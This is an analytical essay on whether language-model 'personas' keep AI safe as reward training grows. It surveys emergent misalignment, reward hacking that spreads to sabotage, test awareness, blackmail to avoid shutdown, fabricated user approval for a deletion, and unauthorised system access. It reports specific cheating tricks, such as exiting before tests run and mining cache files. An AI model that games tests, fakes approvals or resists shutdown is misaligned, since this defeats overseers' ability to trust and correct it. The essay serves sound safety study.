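The idea that a predictor has no goals of its own owes a lot to "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. In it, janus argued that models like GPT were not agents, genies or oracles, the three kinds of advanced AI that researchers in the 2010s had mostly imagined. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* illustrates these three kinds with climate change. An agent would set about stopping global warming by itself. If told to, a genie would write an angry letter to the coal industry, then wait for its next order. An oracle would explain how best to stop global warming.

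janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person climbing a hill and a rock rolling down it, and they favour neither. A language model can likewise continue a speech by an ambitious politician or a description of a rock. janus called the model the simulator and the things in the text simulacra. Simulacra can have goals, but the simulator doesn't need any.

Given the record of a chess game between two beginners, a good predictor continues it with beginners' mistakes, even if it could work out better moves. A system built to win would play the better moves.

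But janus also pointed out that a good enough predictor could simulate agents with any goals. So the simulator's lack of goals provides little safety when someone asks it to continue text written by a dangerous agent.

### Asking for something unlikely

Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied this problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Conditioning a model means giving it text that makes some continuations more likely than others. To get safety research out of a powerful predictor, someone might write the heading of an excellent paper dated ten years in the future and let the model continue. The model then has to predict who would have written such a paper, and by that date the most likely author might be an AI, possibly a malicious one.

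Asking a predictive model for better work can make it more likely to predict what a malicious AI would write, because the request conditions the model on something less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a future paper coming from a malicious AI. If people write a good paper one time in ten and the AI does so one time in two, a good paper has about a 0.5% chance of coming from the AI. If people write a brilliant paper one time in 10,000 and the AI does so one time in ten, that chance rises to 50% for a brilliant paper.

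Hubinger and colleagues still thought the approach could be useful. If the model puts the chance that a malicious superintelligence already exists well below 50%, asking it to predict a world where things went well can work much better than just hoping they will.

### An assistant that nobody had written

Most people use models whose post-training has given them a fairly stable character. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) traces where that character came from. When developers first wrote dialogues between a user and a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no record of one. The developers specified little beyond being helpful, honest and harmless, and the model had to predict the rest. Once real assistants were in use, text by and about them entered the training data of later models and filled in more of the character.

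nostalgebraist worries that safety researchers have been writing part of this character by accident, because so much of their published work describes AI that turns against people. In follow-up comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist doesn't ask them to stop discussing the risks. The proposal is that developers should write the whole character deliberately, as a novelist would, and be honest with it about what it is. Helpfulness would then follow from the character and wouldn't need separate training.

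Bad examples can be hard to remove once they are in the data. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a two-hour conversation in 2023 in which a Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus imagines later models that imitate Sydney and developers who penalise any mention of it, which might teach the models to hide the influence instead of losing it. janus would rather train a model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs from Sydney.

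### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combined these ideas into a more definite theory, the persona selection model, in February 2026. A persona is a character that a language model has learned to simulate from its training text. The theory makes four claims:

1. In pretraining, a model learns a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
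2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example makes the personas that would have given that reply more likely, and the others less likely.
3. The result is still a distribution, over possible versions of a character called the Assistant. What users write can therefore still change which version they get.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

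In standard notation, the second claim is

$$P(c\mid \text{training})\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

where c is a persona, P(c) is its probability after pretraining, and y_i is the reply to input x_i in training example i.

Under the theory, post-training can add skills. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The model can also simulate the Assistant badly. Some models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few people with their mathematical ability would make. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so has a scientist in the story state the wrong figure. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any strange mistake to poor simulation.

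### Learning malice from insecure code

The theory's best-known test comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted a security flaw without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. On the eight selected questions, neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code ever gave a misaligned answer.

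On the persona selection model, the training examples are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. An invented calculation with three personas shows how this could work:

| Persona | Probability before training | Chance of adding an unrequested flaw | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 0.3% |
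| Careless | 9.9% | 2% | 59% | 14% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 15% | 86% |

The table also helps with a commenter's objection that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could have explained the model staying harmless just as well. In the table, carelessness is the best explanation of one flaw but a much weaker explanation of a flaw in every reply. One of the post's authors also replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary slips, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that lets anyone read, change and run a file.

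The objection still has some force, because the theory mostly explains results that were already known. The calculation also fits the observed results poorly. It implies that almost only the malicious persona would remain after 6,000 examples, but the real model gave ordinary answers most of the time. Part of this gap may come from personas that the table leaves out, such as someone who sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant. Even so, post-training only loosely resembles weighing evidence.

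Other experiments of this kind are harder to explain. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, with claims such as that the United States had 38 states. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had earlier trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

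### Changing what bad behaviour implies

If the theory is right, training on the same insecure code should do less damage when the user has asked for it. All three personas in the table would then write it about equally often, so the examples would be almost no evidence of the Assistant's character. Betley and colleagues tested this by adding a request for insecure code for a computer security class to the training examples. The model trained on them didn't become broadly misaligned.

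Nevan Wichers, Daniel Tan and their respective colleagues developed this into inoculation prompting, a method in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with instructions saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Without those instructions, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

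The method has also worked with reinforcement learning. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although it cheated as much as before.

These results are better evidence for the persona selection model than emergent misalignment is. A simpler theory, in which harmful outputs in training make harmful outputs more common, wouldn't predict that one sentence in the request could make so much difference. Inoculation is limited as a safeguard, though, because developers have to know which bad behaviour to ask for.

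### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers have also looked for personas in a model's internal activity. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Features found in a base model mostly still work after post-training. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

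Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. They found a feature that controlled much of the bad behaviour. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model draw on a type of character it had already learned.

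In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the internal activity of several models as they played many different characters. The main direction of variation ran from characters unlike the Assistant to characters like it, with helpful human professionals near the Assistant's end. Pushing a model away from that end made it seem to forget that it was an AI. The direction was already present in the base models, before post-training. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end, after which it behaved less like the Assistant.

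This is good evidence that post-training reuses what a model learned from text, but it doesn't rule out that post-training also adds new features. Features carried over from human writing may be easier for people to recognise than features learned later from scratch. If so, researchers will tend to find the carried-over features, which are more reassuring.

### From operating system to shoggoth

How reassuring the theory is depends on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the Assistant explains all of it, making the system safe reduces to giving one character good intentions. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities:

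| View | What else could pursue goals | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The model only runs the simulation | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between personas | Not entirely |
| Actor | Another human-like persona, which plays the Assistant | Only if it plays the part faithfully |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or a plot in which the Assistant goes bad | No |
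| Shoggoth | The model itself, with goals that may be quite alien | No |

The shoggoth is a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. People who work on AI often draw it wearing a smiling mask, which stands for the Assistant.

The router is the least familiar of these ideas and possibly the most practical worry. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a more entertaining persona. The system as a whole would then aim to keep users online, even if no persona did. A router could also deceive users. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could answer questions about them as a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020. That persona would not be lying, so a test for signs of lying might find none.

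One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would get a probability problem, which it prefers, if the coin landed heads, and would have to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. It continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model was close to even, as would be expected of a pure predictor.

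The shoggoth view doesn't get much support either. Outside a conversation, post-trained models mostly write the same kind of text as base models, with no sign of a separate agenda. Reusing the model's existing machinery for simulating people with goals is also easier than building an alien agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. They remain unsure which view is right.

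That uncertainty also applies to the methods developers use to make models safe. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* considers three popular methods and concludes that the effect of each depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour its persona explains.

### Good and bad AI characters in the training text

If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, developers could give them better examples. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They described situations to the models and counted how often the models chose a misaligned action. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

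Hubinger had expected post-training to overwhelm the effects of text about misaligned AI. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Hubinger imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. Such text might change the odds between them by a couple of bits, where each bit is a factor of two, but post-training would change them far more. Suppose the odds start at eight to one in favour of the good persona and the text reduces them to two to one. If post-training then adds 20 bits in its favour, the odds end up at about two million to one instead of eight million to one, a difference nobody would notice.

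Tice's result suggests that real training is messier than this. But the models were small, and the leading companies use far more post-training, so Hubinger could still be right about the systems that matter most. If post-training can overwhelm bad examples in the pretraining text, as he argues, it can also overwhelm good ones.

### How far reward can move a predictor

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical result that makes this more precise. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The training then maximises

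$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where R is the reward, π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities and π gives the trained model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they separate. β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

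Reinforcement learning with a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. This has the same form as the formula for personas, and Korbak and two colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it amounts to updating a prior belief on evidence. On this reading, the training is a kind of conditioning, and the result is still in some sense a predictor.

Suppose a base model gives one response a probability of 0.1 and another 0.9, and the first earns a reward of 1 while the second earns 0. With β at 1, the first response has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, and the second has a weight of 0.9, so the first response's probability rises to about 23%. With β at 0.1, the first response's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability rises to over 99.9%.

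Now add a third response, an exploit that the base model would produce about once in a million attempts and that earns a reward of 2:

| β | Common response (reward 0) | Better response (reward 1) | Exploit (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | Almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With weak optimisation, the trained model mostly produces responses that were fairly likely under the base model, which in practice are ones a person might plausibly write. The properties that make predictors seem safe should therefore largely survive. With strong optimisation, the reward almost entirely determines the model's responses. At a β of 0.05, one extra point of reward outweighs a difference in original probability of nearly 500 million to one. The formula never gives any probability to a response that had zero probability under the base model, but language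 models give almost every response some probability.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. A one-in-a-million exploit may never come up in a real run, and a run that stops early stays closer to its starting point. But some recent methods for training reasoning models leave out the penalty, which removes the explicit limit on how far the model can move from that point. Experiments on reward training would have to show how much of the original character survives in practice.

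### Harmful characters and limited abilities

Even a pure predictor can simulate somebody dangerous. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In another case, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal. An agent that acted on such a goal could do the same harm whether it learned it from a story or from a reward. Scientist AI is partly an attempt to keep a predictor's lack of goals while removing its imitation of people.

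Characters built from human-like concepts can still be bad, but people have a better chance of recognising when they are. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which researchers can look for inside a model because the training text is full of examples.

Language models may also have a good safety record partly because they have been weak. A model that loses track of its aim after a few pages can't carry out a long plan, whatever character it is playing. A better predictor can simulate a more competent schemer, so the rapid improvement in pretraining during 2026 could increase the risk even if reward training had stayed the same.

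Post-training accounts for much of the rest of the safety record. Base models will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a recipe, and the model in Tice's study, when pretrained on ordinary data, chose the misaligned action almost half the time. Pretraining seems to provide a good starting point. A few thousand examples can produce a polite and honest assistant because the model already knows what politeness and honesty are. The insecure-code experiment shows that a few thousand examples can also make a model misaligned.

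It is unclear whether the persona selection model is becoming less accurate. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed it getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. In April 2026 nostalgebraist, also without measurements, reported in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' characters seemed to be getting less coherent as the models got more capable.

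Marks and colleagues suggest where the theory might fail. Playing a helpful character is an easy way to do well when training consists of conversations. It would be much less useful to a system that learned to read industrial sensors or operate equipment in hundreds of factories at once, because no person in the training text has done anything like that.

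## What happens to safety as training rewards results

Programming tasks with flawed tests show on a small scale how reward can pull a model away from its helpful character. A helpful programmer fixes the bug, but an automatic reward usually depends only on whether the tests pass, and a model can make flawed tests pass without fixing the bug.

### How cheating earns reward

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to write it again. The reward comes from running the program's original tests. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another it took apart a compiled library to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor caught both tricks with AI monitoring tools.

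Training favours cheating more as tasks get harder, because honest work succeeds less often. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, unless a monitor catches it, in which case it earns 0. If the monitor catches half of all cheating, the average reward for cheating is 0.5, so training favours honest work that succeeds 60% of the time. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, training favours cheating unless the monitor catches more than 90% of it.

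Developers can't avoid this by keeping tasks easy, because a model learns little from problems it always solves. Cursor made its tasks harder during training and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Anthropic also finds that it gets harder to reduce reward hacking and improve monitoring as models advance.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking becomes more than a collection of local bugs once models can reason about how developers evaluate them. Claude Mythos 5.1 showed signs of such reasoning early in its reinforcement learning, when it mentioned a grader in most of its long coding attempts although the tasks hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic thinks the model usually didn't go on to exploit the grader.

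### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the main study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training and that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to exit the program with a success code before any test had run.

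The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on every test of misalignment, although nobody had trained it in the behaviors those tests measure. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary training on human feedback fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training and preventing the cheating both worked better. Inoculation prompting also removed most of the wider misalignment.

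Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time after 24 training steps, and misalignment rose along with the cheating. In one test of misalignment, the model could invent a rule violation by a human colleague to gain more responsibility. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

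Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same message beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model approved of reward hacking in conversation and defended that view when challenged. But when it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

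It is unclear how reliable the remedies are. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem so that it reappears only in certain contexts, much as the model in Anthropic's study behaved well in chat and badly as an agent. The experiments also made cheating unusually easy to learn, so they show that it can spread to other behaviour but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

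### Does the Assistant still explain the behaviour?

Post-training can also change a model's behaviour when the Assistant isn't speaking. In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its preferred task even when it was completing a user's message. Marks and colleagues also gave it the opening of a document on how to make a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, and the model changed the subject every time.

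These particular preferences are reassuring, but they show that the finished model is no longer a neutral predictor. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. In either case, worse preferences could spread in the same way.

The simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices, after people told it to maximise profit, is harder to interpret. The training text describes plenty of businesspeople who fixed prices, so a persona could explain the behaviour. RL could also have strengthened the model's pursuit of results and weakened its other habits. We can't tell which explanation is right from the outcome alone.

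Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects agency training to matter much more once it uses more computing power than pretraining. In *AI 2027*, safety training gives a model the identity of a helpful, honest assistant, which training on long tasks then distorts. The model comes to define honesty so narrowly that it no longer interferes with its tasks, and lying to finish a task starts to seem acceptable. It gradually starts to pursue means, such as gathering resources, for their own sake. With enough further training, the original identity becomes unrecognisable.

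That is a scenario, though each step is plausible. Computing power is probably a poor guide to when it would happen, because what the training rewards matters at least as much as how much training there is. Training on six thousand examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's character, while a huge amount of RL on honest work might change a model's character very little.

Marks and colleagues partly agree with Kokotajlo. They expect much larger post-training to create more room for agency that doesn't come from any persona. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training already adds anything fundamentally new. Models had trouble learning encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

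However, they did not have the impression that the persona model was getting less accurate during 2025. New models also learn from text about earlier AI assistants, so their training data may come to include a familiar character even for work no human has done. If the balance between the training stages does matter, that adds to Kaplan's worry that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards heavy RL on weaker base models.

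### Misbehaviour in the Claude models of 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on cheating during training. In September 2026 it compared Mythos 5.1 with the models it had released since Claude Opus 4.6, using AI classifiers to screen training attempts:

| Behaviour in training | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward, on coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | About 0.06% |
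| Attempts to find answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials | Up to about 28% | About 20% |
| False reports about its own work | 0.46% and 0.59% for the two oldest, 0.16% to 0.30% for later ones | 0.18% |

The trend is encouraging, especially for cheating that earned reward, because training reinforces it. But the number of rewarded cheats also depends on how many attempts the model makes in training. If a company cuts the rate from 0.44% to 0.06% and then runs about seven times as many attempts, it rewards about as many cheats as before.

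Results were worse when models worked on a computer screen. Some of Anthropic's training tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password, and the model earned reward by guessing one. When Anthropic then tested its models on new tasks with the same obstacle, every model tried to get past the login every time, and Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20% of attempts. On a separate set of unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward-hacked about 15% of the time.

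Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged cheating or left room for it, and removed them from future runs for the time being. This is evidence from real training that reward hacking spreads to new tasks. The hacking spread to other kinds of cheating, but Anthropic doesn't report the general malice that MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

Serious misbehaviour was rare when Anthropic itself used Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. The company's monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, always to finish a user's task. In one case, a deletion required the user's approval, and the model invented a quotation from the user approving it.

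Rare events can still do damage when models are very capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models' usual cybersecurity safeguards were off in all these tests.

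After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept that estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same rating for Mythos 5.2.

Broader tests don't show behaviour getting steadily worse as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Opus 5 had the best result up to that point on Anthropic's automated audit, in which one AI model probes another in thousands of simulated situations. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse. Developers were improving their countermeasures over the same period, so the results don't show what more RL would do without them.

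Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated less than Opus 5.5 in one set of tests, but some of the improvement may come from a better ability to recognise tests. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the models tasks with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated on average about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on one task, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time normally and 7% when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

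### Five safety methods under three shifts

Google DeepMind acknowledges that many of its safety methods would not suit a new paradigm, but some could fail long before one arrives. For example, AlphaZero belongs to the current paradigm as DeepMind defines it, but it doesn't write out reasoning that people could read or have a character that stories could shape.

The table gives rough judgements for five common methods. For the shift in architecture, it assumes a system that does not start from text.

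| Method | What it relies on | Shift in use | Shift in training | Shift in architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | The model works through problems in words that reflect what it is doing | More to read, but also more to check | Weaker if reward favours shorthand or harmless-looking text | Mostly lost |
| Interpretability | Researchers can recognise the concepts inside the network | Little change | Weaker as training adds unfamiliar features | Tools carry over, but many findings don't |
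| Shaping character through data | A character learned from text drives behaviour | Works, with less evidence on long tasks | Weaker if reward conflicts with the character | Mostly lost |
| Human feedback | People can tell good work from bad | Harder as tasks get longer | Competes with automatic rewards | Possible, but harder to give in words |
| Behavioural tests | Systems act the same in tests as in real use | Realistic tests cost more | Weaker if the model learns to recognise tests | Still possible, with new tests |

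**Reading the model's reasoning** works best when a model has to write its thoughts down to solve a problem and has no reason to write them for an audience. A model rewarded for results can earn the reward even if its written reasoning is incomplete or unreadable. If developers also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn not to write it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control what appeared in its reasoning better than almost any earlier Claude model, and took this as weak evidence that it would be harder to monitor. Its reasoning was slightly harder to follow than Opus 5's but easier than Mythos 5's, so there is no clear decline in readability yet.

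Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether the persona model predicts that reasoning will stay readable. If a model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should stay readable. If it treats the reasoning as scratch work, there is less reason to expect that. Models that reason without words would leave no written record of their reasoning in either case, though people could still check what they do. In several of the Fable 5.1 cases, a separate safeguard blocked the command before it ran.

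**Interpretability** is easier with language models because researchers have a huge supply of examples. To find out how a network represents deception, they can show it thousands of passages in which people deceive each other. A system trained without text would need different examples, but it might still learn familiar concepts. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, and found that it represented many concepts chess players use, such as whether an opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Chess has fixed rules and centuries of human analysis, so this is only modest evidence that researchers would find familiar concepts in a system running a factory.

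**Shaping character through data** already has trouble with a shift in training, as Jose and Stastny's work with synthetic documents shows. Elsewhere in their study, similar documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model hadn't previously connected with it. The method seems better at creating new associations than at breaking old ones. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of alignment documents often did not survive later post-training. The good results that Tice and colleagues had with stories about well-behaved AI may therefore depend on the training that follows.

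**Human feedback** gets harder to give as tasks get longer. A person can compare two short answers in a minute, but can't easily find the one bad decision in an agent's record of several hundred thousand tokens. Cursor addresses this by inserting a short hint where the model went wrong. With the hint, the model usually gives more probability to a better action, and Cursor then trains it to do the same without the hint. This lets developers correct a single step without changing the reward for the whole task, though a person or another model still has to notice the mistake.

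**Behavioural tests** don't depend on language, so they could still work after all three shifts, but a shift in use creates more situations to test. Anthropic says its audit has blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of agents, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Outside testers also caught incidents that the company's own tests had missed. Progress on one test doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its older blackmail tests, but also new failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records or hid changes to code.

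Recognising tests is a bigger threat to this method, because it could make a model look safer without making it safer. Anthropic examined its models' internals and found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, had already listed hidden awareness of tests among the limits of its safety argument, along with the possibility of dangerous tendencies changing suddenly with scale.

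### Could explicit goals be safer?

LeCun thinks moving away from language models would improve safety. In his view, a language model has no component that holds its goals or rules. Post-training makes bad outputs less likely, but it can cover only a tiny share of what people might type. LeCun's planner would instead check every action against objectives its designers had written, including guardrails.

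Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a knife. A short route past a person has a task penalty of 4, and a longer route has a penalty of 9. If the guardrail adds 50 for moving a knife close to someone, the totals are 54 and 9, so the robot takes the longer route. People can read and change that rule, which applies to every plan the robot considers, whereas RL on a language model doesn't give them control this direct.

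The guarantee holds only if the robot's predictions are accurate. If the world model fails to predict that someone is about to step into the longer route, the guardrail won't protect them. Searching through more plans makes such errors more dangerous. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 1,000, a planner that considers 20 dangerous plans has about a 2% chance of finding one that passes, while a planner that considers 10,000 will find about ten. If those plans also score best on the task, the planner will choose one of them.

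Many important rules are also much harder to write than a rule about knives. Nobody has a formula for deception that a program could apply to a predicted state of the world. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggested built-in drives for social behaviour, such as one that makes the joy of nearby people rewarding. In a 2023 reply, Byrnes argued that this leaves the main alignment problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to specify such drives so that a very capable system satisfies them in ways people want. For instance, a system could make people look joyful by drugging them. The critic in LeCun's design also learns from experience, so part of what drives the system isn't written down.

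Byrnes extended the argument in the second *Foom & Doom* essay. If the reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying teaches a system to avoid getting caught lying. The system can do that by being honest or by deceiving carefully, and careful deception sometimes earns more reward. Byrnes thinks a safe brain-like agent would need rewards that depend on what it is thinking, perhaps modelled on human social instincts, but doesn't claim to know how to build them.

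LeCun expects engineers to improve the objectives gradually, as they made jet engines reliable through long refinement. That is reasonable for robots that fail visibly and that people can switch off, but much less convincing for a system that can hide its failures. There is also little evidence yet from working machines. V-JEPA 2 chose movements only by how close they would bring the robot to its goal, so its robot trials did not test guardrails.

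Byrnes's objection also applies to language models once their training rewards results. A coding model that earns reward whenever a monitor misses its cheating has the same incentive as the agent Byrnes describes. Unlike that agent, the coding model started by learning from a great deal of human writing about honesty, but the experiments on reward hacking show that training can make it act against what it learned from that writing.
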